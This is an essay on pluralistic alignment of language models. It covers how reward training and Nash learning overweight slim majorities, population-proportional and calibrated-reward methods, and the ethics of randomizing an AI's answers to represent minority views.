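Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two responses, x and y, where 51 percent of people prefer x. An accurate reward model scores x higher by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. If nothing else constrains the policy, its average score is highest when it always gives x, so maximizing that score loses the 51-49 split that the reward model recorded correctly.

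Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced, does without scores. It looks for a policy π that solves

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′),

where P is the chance that a random person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. With a 51–49 split, the policy that always gives x wins against every other policy, so the larger group again gets everything. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that both methods also flip from always x to always y if the split moves to 49–51.

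With more than two responses, unrestrained reward training picks the one with the highest Borda score, meaning the highest average win rate against the others. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model matches each response's actual average win rate. In that model, a response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so rewards and average win rates rank the responses in the same order. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that this favors responses most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others reject. They also report that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so a 51–49 split enters training as 100–0.

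Nash learning without restraint amounts to a maximal lottery, so it mixes responses only when there is a tie or a cycle. Munos and colleagues use such a cycle to argue that their method reflects diversity better than reward training. In a version with round numbers, 30 percent of people prefer b to a, 35 percent prefer a to c, and 35 percent prefer c to b, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Reward training always gives a, while Nash learning gives a and b 35 percent each and c 30 percent. These probabilities are not proportional to the sizes of the groups, since b gets 35 percent though its group is 30 percent of people, and c gets 30 percent though its group is 35 percent. They come from the margins in the cycle.

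### The pull of the starting model

In practice, developers restrain the policy by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the penalty has strength τ and the starting model gives response x probability π₀(x), the best policy sets

π(x) in proportion to π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/τ).

The table shows the final probability of x under this formula for the 51–49 split, assuming x and y are the only responses.

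| Strength of the penalty | Start at 10% | Start at 50% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 10% | 51% | 90% |
| τ = 0.1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| τ = 0.01 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

Only one cell in the table matches the public. A weak penalty exaggerates a slim majority, and a strong one preserves whatever the starting model favored. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme result, in which minority preferences practically vanish. They apply it mainly to bias inherited from the starting model, whereas *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) applies it to training with little or no penalty.

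Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, although the reward models rated many pairs as close. A likely reason is length, since each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. But comparing individual responses exaggerates the problem for opinions. A view can be worded in many ways, and its share of the mixture is the total probability of all those wordings, which may be substantial even if each one is very unlikely.

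The penalty has a similar effect on Nash learning. Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that if the pairwise preferences fit a single scale of scores, Nash learning with the penalty gives the same mixture as reward training with those scores. Preferences between two responses always fit such a scale, so in the two-group case the mixture from Nash learning with the penalty also depends on the starting model.

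Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety. If the policy maximizes the average of r(x) − ln π(x), the best mixture gives each response a probability proportional to e^r(x), which is exactly 51–49 here. But almost all strings of tokens are gibberish, and the bonus rewards producing those too. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity, which is low for natural text, of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. A second version gives the bonus only for responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. However, the target is still the reward model, which may not accurately reflect what people want.

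### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues set out to make the mixture proportional by design. They assume that each person ranks all M candidate responses, and they group people by first choice. If w_k is the fraction of people whose first choice is response k, a method should satisfy four axioms:

- Monotonicity: moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
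- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks x above y, then x gets at least as much probability as y. This is much weaker than efficiency as defined earlier.
- Population-proportional alignment: π(k)/w_k ≥ α for every response k that is someone's first choice, where α is positive and may depend on the rankings. At α = 1, every group gets its full share.
- Population-bounded manipulability: whatever rankings a group reports, its favorite gets a probability of at most γ₁w_k + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can therefore make its favorite certain only if it is the whole population.

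Reward training and Nash learning both fail the last two axioms. Random dictatorship meets all four and achieves α = 1, but no method can reproduce it from pairwise comparisons alone. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations:

| | Rankings, from best to worst | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Population A | ⅓ xyz, ⅓ yxz, ⅓ zxy | x ⅓, y ⅓, z ⅓ |
| Population B | ⅔ xyz, ⅓ zyx | x ⅔, y 0, z ⅓ |

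In both populations, two thirds of people prefer x to y, two thirds prefer x to z, and two thirds prefer y to z. A method that uses only these fractions must treat the populations alike, even though a third of people in A like y best and nobody in B does.

The missing information is which choices come from the same person. A third of population A would choose both y over x and x over z, but nobody in B would. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes research showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on features of the responses, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, while one is not.

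### Estimating the size of each group

Pairwise comparisons still limit how large each group can be. People whose first choice is response i prefer it to every alternative, so their fraction of the population can't exceed i's lowest vote share in any two-way comparison. Kim and colleagues call this upper bound uᵢ, and their rule makes each probability proportional to it:

π(i) = uᵢ / (the sum of all the bounds).

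For populations A and B, the bounds are 2/3 for x and 1/3 each for y and z, which gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In A, the supporters of y and z get three quarters of their share, as do the supporters of x and of z in B.

Since wᵢ is never more than uᵢ, each group gets at least its share divided by the sum of the bounds. Developers can compute that sum from the comparisons, so they know how far the mixture could be from proportional. With two responses, the bounds equal the group sizes and the mixture is exactly proportional, which means 51–49 in the earlier case.

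With many responses, the guarantee can be weak. Kim and colleagues show that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. If every comparison is tied, some response gets a probability of at most 1/M, yet half the population may rank that response first and the other half last. Their rule always reaches 2/M, which for ten responses guarantees each group only a fifth of its share. It reaches 2/M because the vote shares of any two responses against each other sum to 1, so their bounds sum to at most 1, and all M bounds sum to at most M/2.

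An example from the same paper shows how a lie affects the methods' results. Suppose 30 percent of people rank the responses xyz, 45 percent yxz and 25 percent zxy. The 45 percent group then falsely reports yzx, moving its second choice to last place. The table gives the probabilities of x, y and z.

| Method | Honest rankings | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 30%, 45%, 25% | 30%, 45%, 25% |
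| Reward training, no penalty | 100%, 0, 0 | 0, 100%, 0 |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 100%, 0, 0 | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Proportional to the bounds | 44%, 36%, 20% | 30%, 45%, 25% |

Under the proportional rule, the lie raises y's chance only to the 45 percent its supporters already deserved. In general, a group that makes up a fraction w of the population can't push its favorite's chance above (1 + w)/2. This limit is loose for small groups, since a tenth of the population could in principle reach 55 percent.

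### Trading proportionality for majority support

Some developers may want a response that beats all others in two-way votes to receive most of the probability. No method can always choose such a response with certainty and also give every group a positive fraction of its share, as any 51–49 split shows. Kim and colleagues therefore add a "soft-max" setting, β, which makes π(i) proportional to

uᵢ · e^(βuᵢ).

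At β = 0 this is the proportional rule. With a 60–40 split, the larger group's response has a 65 percent chance of being chosen at β = 1 and a 92 percent chance at β = 10. As β grows, the probability of choosing the response with the largest bound approaches 100 percent, and a response that beats all others always has the largest bound.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, using 100,000 simulated comparisons in each of 50 runs. The win rate is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the method's pick to a randomly chosen movie.

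| Method | Win rate | Proportionality (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule, β = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Reward training | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |

Raising β moved the rule from the first row to the second. The bounds averaged 0.19, so they summed to about 3.8 and guaranteed an α of only about 0.26, but the actual α was almost twice that. A group that misreported its rankings gained 6.1 percentage points on average under reward training, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new rule at β = 1.

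The results with a language model are less convincing. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on three tasks. In one, it named a favorite color out of ten, based on comparisons by 1,000 simulated people. In the other two, it answered general prompts for a population split 80–20, between elementary school students and PhD students in one task and between people who like a friendly style and those who like an unfriendly one in the other. GPT-4.1 simulated these groups. Kim and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Here they measured the win rate against the untrained model.

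| Task | Method | Win rate | Proportionality (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | β = 0 | 62% | 0.09 |
| | β = 1 | 84% | 0.0003 |
| | Direct preference optimization | 86% | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | β = 0 | 76% | 0.14 |
| | β = 1 | 76% | 0.13 |
| | Direct preference optimization | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style | β = 0 | 84% | 0.50 |
| | β = 1 | 85% | 0.36 |
| | Direct preference optimization | 85% | 0.38 |

In theory, α should be at least 0.2 for ten colors and exactly 1 for two groups. The trained model fell far short of both, so the finished policy lost much of the formula's proportionality. Some of the gap may be measurement error, since GPT-4.1 also judged which group each general response suited. On the expertise task, the new rule was hardly more proportional than the ordinary method.

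Paraphrases can also give a view more than its proportional share. Suppose the public splits 60–40 between x and y, but the list of candidates contains two wordings of x that people like equally. Each wording ties with the other and beats y by 60 to 40. The proportional rule then gives the two wordings 71 percent together, and the variety bonus of Xiao and colleagues gives them 75 percent. Language models generate their own candidate lists, which contain many near-copies. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a remedy for reward training that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

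### Several rewards instead of one

Another way to preserve disagreement is to train several reward models and mix them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward model a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses x and y to a prompt, the reward models that score x above y have a total weight equal to the fraction of people who prefer x. The error is the average squared difference between that weight and that fraction. Developers then train a separate policy on each reward model and choose one at random, using the weights as probabilities. If people split 51–49 between two responses, each policy may favor one side completely, but the mixture is still proportional.

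One reward for each person would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody observes people's complete preferences. Even with a single prompt and exact vote fractions, finding a perfectly calibrated collection is intractable unless P = NP. An approximately calibrated collection can be small, because the number of rewards needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

To find such a collection, Halpern and colleagues train one reward on the vote fractions, train the next on the remaining errors, readjust the weights, and repeat. They used Llama-3-8B to build collections of eight rewards for each of four datasets. Humans had judged the responses in three of the datasets, and models had judged them in the fourth. On new prompts, just two to four rewards were better calibrated than any single reward that always ranks the majority's choice higher, and the gains leveled off at about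 six. This comparison is weak in one respect, because a single Bradley–Terry reward can also express a 70–30 split through the gap between two scores. Unlike the single reward, though, the collection keeps its proportions when each policy is optimized hard.

A calibrated collection might still contain extreme rewards. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove any reward that disagrees with people far more than the best possible reward does, with only a limited loss of calibration. But the theorem offers little protection on contested questions. In one of the datasets, the average majority was only 63 percent, so even the best reward disagreed with 37 percent of the judgments, and no reward could disagree three times as often.

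Pairwise calibration also doesn't guarantee proportional chances for first choices. Two rewards that rank the responses xyz and zyx, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, reproduce every pairwise vote in population A. But neither reward would lead a policy to choose y, which a third of A likes best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that overcoming it would require richer data, such as rankings or choices of the best response from three or more.

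### Measuring the match with a population

In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and co-authors named the general aim distributional pluralism, meaning that a model's outputs follow the distribution of views in a population. They distinguished this from presenting the whole range of reasonable answers at once, and from letting users steer the model toward a particular perspective. Sampling from a calibrated collection of policies is one way to pursue distributional pluralism, while the other two aims don't require a lottery.

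Older models were far from proportional. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and others in which language models often put more than 99 percent probability on the dominant opinion. In the 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues report an α of 0.09 to 0.50 for Qwen, which describes the match with simulated populations. Halpern and colleagues compare rewards with the votes of annotators, who average three to eight per comparison in the datasets with human judgments. They do not measure how often the resulting policies give each answer. Neither experiment compares a model's answers with a representative survey, so a good score would not show that the model is proportional to the public it serves.

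### What to draw at random, and how often

A policy meant to reflect a 60–40 split can draw a side for each response, each conversation, or a longer period. The chances are 60–40 in each case, but the results differ.

Halpern and colleagues propose drawing a policy at random for each request, mainly for creative work such as stories and images, where variety is welcome in itself. In a conversation that returns to the same disagreement ten times, independent draws would all favor the same side only 0.6 percent of the time, so nearly every user would see the model contradict itself. Users could also get the answer they prefer by asking again, since three attempts produce the minority's answer at least once 78 percent of the time.

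Drawing once per conversation avoids the contradictions. The system can pick one policy from the collection at the start and keep it throughout. A single policy can do the same if it is trained to stay with the side it has already taken, because its prompt includes the conversation so far.

Longer periods make the model more predictable but the shares less reliable. The table assumes that this disagreement comes up in a million of a service's responses each year, spread over 100,000 conversations.

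| One draw for each | Draws per year | Typical deviation from a 40% share |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1,000,000 | 0.05 points |
| Conversation | 100,000 | 0.15 points |
| Month, for all users | 12 | 14 points |

If one draw each month applied to everyone, the minority would typically get between three and seven months of the year. Drawing separately for each user would keep the minority's overall share close to 40 percent, but each user would still get only one side for the whole month.

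The unit also determines which opinions appear together. Suppose the public splits 60–40 on two questions, and the same people form the minority on both. If the model draws separately for each answer, then 48 percent of the time it gives a combination of opinions that nobody holds. One draw for both answers prevents this, but only if the developers know which opinions belong together. Kim and colleagues' method estimates group sizes separately for each prompt, so it doesn't link opinions across prompts. A calibrated collection does link them, because each reward covers all prompts, but training on anonymous vote fractions can't confirm that the links are right, since many different populations would produce the same votes on every pair. To draw whole viewpoints in the right proportions, developers would have to record which comparisons came from the same person.

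## Whether a randomized AI represents a minority

Suppose developers could make a model's answers match public opinion exactly, so that 30 percent of its answers to disputed questions reflected a view with 30 percent support. The argument that such a model fairly represents the people who hold that view has five premises.

1. The people affected disagree about how the model should behave, and they must all live with the same behavior.
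2. No compromise would be better for everyone than a draw.
3. Every option in the draw is permissible.
4. A proportional chance of getting its way at least partly satisfies a group's claim to influence.
5. The draw is honest, and people can check it.

If all five hold, a proportional draw is an acceptable way to represent the minority, though perhaps not the only one.

Disagreement of the kind the argument assumes is common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examines GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of national answers to opinion surveys. In 56.8 percent of its question-country pairs, no answer has more than 60 percent support. When researchers simply prompted a model for the national distribution on such questions, it still put too much probability on one answer.

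### Users who can get different answers

Most conversations with a language model are private, so users need not all get the same answer. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues list four ways to use a collection of policies that reflect different views. The system can show several answers side by side, combine them into a consensus statement, pick the policy that fits the user's stated preference, or hold a lottery by drawing a policy at random.

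In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate the choice by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose half of the residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want one with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep the current access for cars. A model that draws one view per answer gives a fifth of its users only the case for keeping access, while a model that sets out all three positions and how many residents hold each includes the smallest group's view in every answer.

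Researchers have nevertheless paid more attention to matching a population's shares than to covering the range of views. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and by the population each one used, counting a paper more than once if it had several of either. Of the 38 resulting entries, 18 concern matching a population's shares, 16 following a specified perspective, and four covering the range of views.

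Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, object to giving everyone the same model behavior. They argue that preferences depend on culture and context, so a supposedly universal model follows the preferences of a narrow group. They would let communities shape models for particular uses. Their two examples, a chatbot that advises voters and a video game character, call for different behavior. On this view, a proportional lottery addresses a problem that developers created by using one behavior everywhere.

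Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what users read and reinforce what they already think. A lottery would expose people to other views, but an answer that presents several views does so more reliably.

The premise that a model behaves the same way for everyone is more convincing when its decisions affect other people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* includes the allocation of kidneys and donated food among its examples. Patients who share a waiting list can't each apply a personal setting to it.

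### Questions of fact

Popularity is a poor guide to truth. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model with access to scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a probability of 10 percent just because 10 percent of people believe in it. If a million users asked a model that followed opinion, about 100,000 would be told that the Earth is flat. The model can instead report the disagreement by telling everyone that the Earth is round and that most people believe so.

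When the evidence is uncertain, the model should report that uncertainty. If 80 percent of people think a drug works but the trials suggest a 30 percent chance that it does, the model should give every user the 30 percent figure.

A defender of lotteries can accept this and use them only for disagreements about values. But many disputes involve both facts and values. People who want strict moderation may believe that it reduces harassment, and their opponents may doubt it. The developers would then have to settle the factual part from evidence before drawing lots on the rest, and the two sides may not agree on where the factual part ends.

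### Looking for a compromise first

A random ballot used as a fallback can give a majority a reason to compromise. But if a model just follows survey percentages, nobody bargains, because the people surveyed never meet. The developers have to look for compromises themselves.

*Algorithmic Impact* offers a way to do this by using the lottery as a minimum. Developers choose the policy with the highest total welfare among those that leave everyone at least as well off as random dictatorship would. Suppose 70 people prefer x and 30 prefer y, and everyone values their preferred option at 1 and the other at 0. A third option qualifies if the 70 value it at 0.7 or more and the 30 at 0.3 or more. Developers need to know how strongly people feel to use this method, and a count of supporters doesn't show that.

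It is debatable whether a compromise should have to pass this test for everyone. Newberry and Ord imagine two moral theories, each of which rates the other's favorite option as barely acceptable. They think an option that both rate as reasonably good would be better than either favorite, even if it falls below the straight line between the two favorites on a graph of each theory's ratings. That line shows the expected ratings of every lottery between the favorites, so their intuition suggests that a guaranteed moderate result can be better than a draw with a slightly higher expected value. A supporter of lotteries could answer that people's ratings already include their dislike of the extremes, so giving extra weight to avoiding them counts that dislike twice.

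### Harmful options

Repeated draws bring the share of draws a group wins closer to its chance of winning each one, but they also make it likely that every option will win at least once. If 2 percent of people favor a reckless option, it has a 2 percent chance of winning a single draw and a 64 percent chance of winning at least one of fifty. If choosing that option even once would do irreversible damage, frequent lotteries are more dangerous than rare ones.

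*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) considers whether random dictatorship could settle the ethics of self-driving cars. It first examines the common alternative of representing each person's values as a list of numbers and averaging the lists. Even when everyone is honest, a minority prevails in less than its share of the disputed cases. If both groups exaggerate strategically and the result settles, it matches the majority's values exactly. Random dictatorship avoids both problems, but the paper reports objections from earlier work. Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should decide "momentous social decisions", and the paper suggests that the ethics of self-driving cars may be one. Vincent Conitzer and others noted that people may trust their colleagues' judgment more than that of a random member of the public.

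A lottery can also harm the minority it is supposed to protect. Suppose an AI system writes a town's public notice about a murder. Ninety-five residents slightly prefer that it include graphic details, while five relatives of the victim would find them unbearable. A proportional draw includes the details 95 percent of the time. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that, in such cases, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare, because it gives each person the same chance of deciding regardless of how much they care.

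The same paper proposes a floor under each person's welfare. It tested the idea on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' responses. Under random dictatorship, ordinary preference training and a rule that maximizes total welfare, some people ended up worse off than if the model had picked between the responses at random. A floor prevents this, but it lowers average welfare, and a higher floor lowers it more. Most of the drop came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet. The extreme losses in the theorem did not occur in any of the paper's four datasets.

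Developers can also screen the options before the draw, excluding them for injustice but not for lack of support, as Saunders proposed for extremist groups. But screening gives power to whoever does it, and a majority can always call the minority's option harmful. Fixing and publishing the criteria before anyone knows how much support each option has would make this harder.

The group must also decide what happens to the shares of people whose option it excludes. Suppose three options have 60, 30 and 10 percent support, and screening removes the last. If the group scales up the other two chances proportionally, they become 67 and 33 percent. If the 10 percent instead vote again and all choose the second option, the chances are 60 and 40 percent.

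Another safeguard is to use lotteries only where any single result matters little. Aziz and colleagues see frequent, low-stakes decisions as the natural setting for new forms of internet voting, and their work on fair mixing starts from such decisions. For an AI model, these could include the tone of a public announcement or the order of topics in a newsletter, but not whether to delete someone's account.

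### Like cases treated unlike

Broome's idea that a chance is a kind of surrogate satisfaction already appears in the debate about AI. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that when a system distributes scarce goods, a draw respects everyone with a claim, including those who get nothing. But people subject to a decision may also have a claim to the same treatment as others in the same position. If a bank switches at random between two lending rules because the public disagrees about them, two identical applicants can get different answers. The rejected applicant may have a reason to complain even if the draw is fair to the public.

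*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews both sides of a similar debate about equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases. Emily Black and colleagues point out that American law requires lenders to justify a refusal, which is difficult if an equally good model would have approved the loan. On the other side, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman worry that if every employer uses the same hiring software, the same applicants will be rejected everywhere, whereas different systems would give them a chance somewhere. Their point supports variety between institutions more than random treatment within one.

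Drawing one rule at random for a whole period avoids part of the difficulty. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) defends random dictatorship partly because members of a group that uses it repeatedly can take turns deciding. If each turn lasts a week, everyone faces the same rule that week, and an applicant can learn which rule was in force. Elections also change the rules from one period to the next, and few people consider that unequal treatment.

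Longer periods also discourage people from asking again until they get the answer they want. Repeated asking would make the answers people act on depend more on persistence than on public opinion. The system could instead keep the first result for each user and question, but it would have to recognize reworded questions and people with several accounts.

### Draws that people can check

You can't tell from a single answer how likely a language model was to give it. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that one fixed model can give each person the expected welfare they would get under random dictatorship, or come as close to it as desired, provided that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. This takes fewer resources than building a model for each person and drawing one, but there is no drawn ballot to inspect.

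*A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (2025) reports its author's impression, without citing a survey, that most voters strongly dislike random dictatorship because they can't tell whether the ballot was drawn at random and because they don't want minorities to win. The author rejects the second reason but partly accepts the first, since an official could discard an unwelcome result and draw again.

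Public randomness can prevent this when the result applies to everyone:

1. The organizers publish the options, their shares and a formula that turns a random number into a choice.
2. They name a future source for the number that they don't control, such as the national lottery drawing on a certain date.
3. After the drawing, anyone can apply the formula and check the result.

Private conversations are harder to check, because outsiders can't see them. An auditor with access to the records could count how often each view prevailed. In 1,000 disputed answers, a 30 percent view should prevail about 300 times, give or take 14, so a total of 250 would be suspicious. But the total could be right even if the company let the minority view prevail only on trivial questions, so the auditor would have to check the important ones separately.

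### Who belongs to the public

A group's proportional share depends on which public the model serves, and someone has to decide that first. Suppose 70 percent of people in a country of 10 million hold a view, but only 20 percent do in a neighboring country of 90 million. Across both countries, the view has 25 percent support, so a shared lottery would choose the behavior its holders prefer 25 percent of the time. A separate lottery for the smaller country would choose it 70 percent of the time.

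In practice, developers have mostly counted whoever supplied the training data. Peter and Devlin note that OpenAI said an early version of preference training aligned a model with "a specific human reference group", which included the company's own staff and the people it paid to label responses. Later projects consulted about 1,000 Americans and 1,500 English speakers. Consulting people does not give them control, and Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic later adopted only one of the principles the 1,000 Americans had voted for. *Algorithmic Impact* similarly argues that whoever chooses the labelers already decides how much each group counts, but it leaves open who should have that power.

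A model can also match the whole population while misrepresenting every group in it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group prefer option A. A model that answers A 20 percent of the time for the first group and 80 percent for the second still answers A half the time overall, matching the combined population. Checking each group separately exposes the error, but small groups are hard to measure accurately. An estimate of a 30 percent share typically has a sampling error of 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and 9 points with 25.

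Fake participants are a greater problem for proportional rules than for majority rule. If 70 people want one behavior and 30 want another, each fake account added to the smaller side raises the chance of its preferred behavior, and forty raise it from 30 to 50 percent. Under majority rule, fake accounts have no effect until there are enough to produce a tie.

### A forum with two views of moderation

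In a forum with a fixed membership, it is mostly clear whom to count. Suppose an AI system moderates a forum of 100 members, 70 of whom want strict rules and 30 of whom want lenient ones. Each week, the strict rules would remove 100 posts that the lenient rules would leave up. Both sets of rules forbid threats and the publication of private addresses, so the members have already ruled out the options that would do serious harm.

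| Method | Share of disputed posts under lenient rules | Predictability | Equal treatment of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strict | 0 | Full | Full |
| Draw for each post | 30%, give or take 0.6 points over a year | None for a single post | Two identical posts get different results 42% of the time |
| Draw for each week | 30%, give or take 6 points over a year | Full once the week's result is public | Full within a week |
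| Fixed rotation | 30% in every ten weeks | Full, far in advance | Full within a week |
| Middle rule | No separate share | Full | Full |
| Personal filters | Each reader chooses | Full | Full for authors, but readers see different forums |

Of the random methods, a separate draw for each post comes closest to 30 percent over a year, but it may serve the majority badly. Suppose strict members mainly want a forum where they never come across a disputed post. With a separate draw for each of 100 posts, they would almost never get a week without one. A weekly draw gives them such weeks 70 percent of the time, even though the average share of posts is the same. What counts as a proportional share therefore depends on whether members care about single posts or about the forum as a whole. People whose posts are removed can also exploit the separate draws by submitting them again.

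A rotation gives the thirty exactly three weeks in ten, but authors can plan their posts around it. If they hold half of the disputed posts they would have made in strict weeks until a lenient one, 650 of every 1,000 disputed posts stay up instead of 300. A weekly draw makes planning harder, though authors can still wait for a lenient week.

The middle rule might hide disputed posts behind a warning that readers can click through. If strict members value this at 0.8 and lenient members at 0.6, both groups do better than under any of the draws, which are worth an average of 0.7 to strict members and 0.3 to lenient members. If strict members value the warning at only 0.65, they do slightly worse than under a draw, while lenient members still do much better. The warning would still be preferable according to the intuition that Newberry and Ord describe.

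Personal filters work better still where a post affects only the person reading it. The system labels each disputed post, and members choose whether to see it. For coarse language, this gives all hundred members what they want, so no draw is needed. But filters don't settle whether members may harshly criticize each other by name, because the person criticized can hide the post while everyone else can still read it. The forum needs a common rule for such posts. If no compromise works, a weekly draw or a rotation gives the thirty a chance or a turn at the rule they prefer, which a permanent strict rule would not.

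For posts that filters can't handle, the choice between a rotation and a draw depends on what the members fear more. A rotation guarantees the thirty their weeks, which matters if the forum may not last long. A draw is better if authors would save their attacks for a week they know will be lenient.

### How people judge randomized decisions

Meyer and colleagues ran the most relevant study of public acceptance. They surveyed 358 adults in the United States and explained that two AI models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular cases. Each participant considered one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumors, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers. They made eight choices between two ways of settling such a disagreement.

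Participants chose a random decision in 27.9 percent of the pairs that included it, and a human expert in 79.5 percent of the pairs that included one. They also tended to prefer keeping the first model's decision to making a random one. The only option about as unpopular as a random decision was automatically giving the affected person the unfavorable result. Random decisions were 11 percentage points more popular for tasks that handed out a benefit than for those that imposed a burden. They were also 8 points more popular when the stakes were low, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

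These results may not apply to disagreements about values. A coin toss between two models that disagree about a tumor ignores information, because an expert may be able to find out which model is right, but an expert can't determine in the same way whether a forum should be strict. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people who accept ordinary lotteries may expect machine learning to find a better answer than chance.

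People seem more willing to use chance when they face a moral choice themselves. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) notes that most surveys about moral decisions force participants to pick one of two options. In the paper's experiments on allocating organs, participants could also choose indecision, such as flipping a coin, and they often did, for various reasons. In the online voting experiment by Heitzig and colleagues, about a third of participants chose the partly random rule over plurality voting.

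None of these studies asked people about an AI system that randomizes to represent a minority, and no other published study seems to have done so. Researchers could study this on a forum like the one above by letting members experience several of the rules before rating them. They would need to report the majority's and minority's ratings separately, because the two groups have different things to lose.
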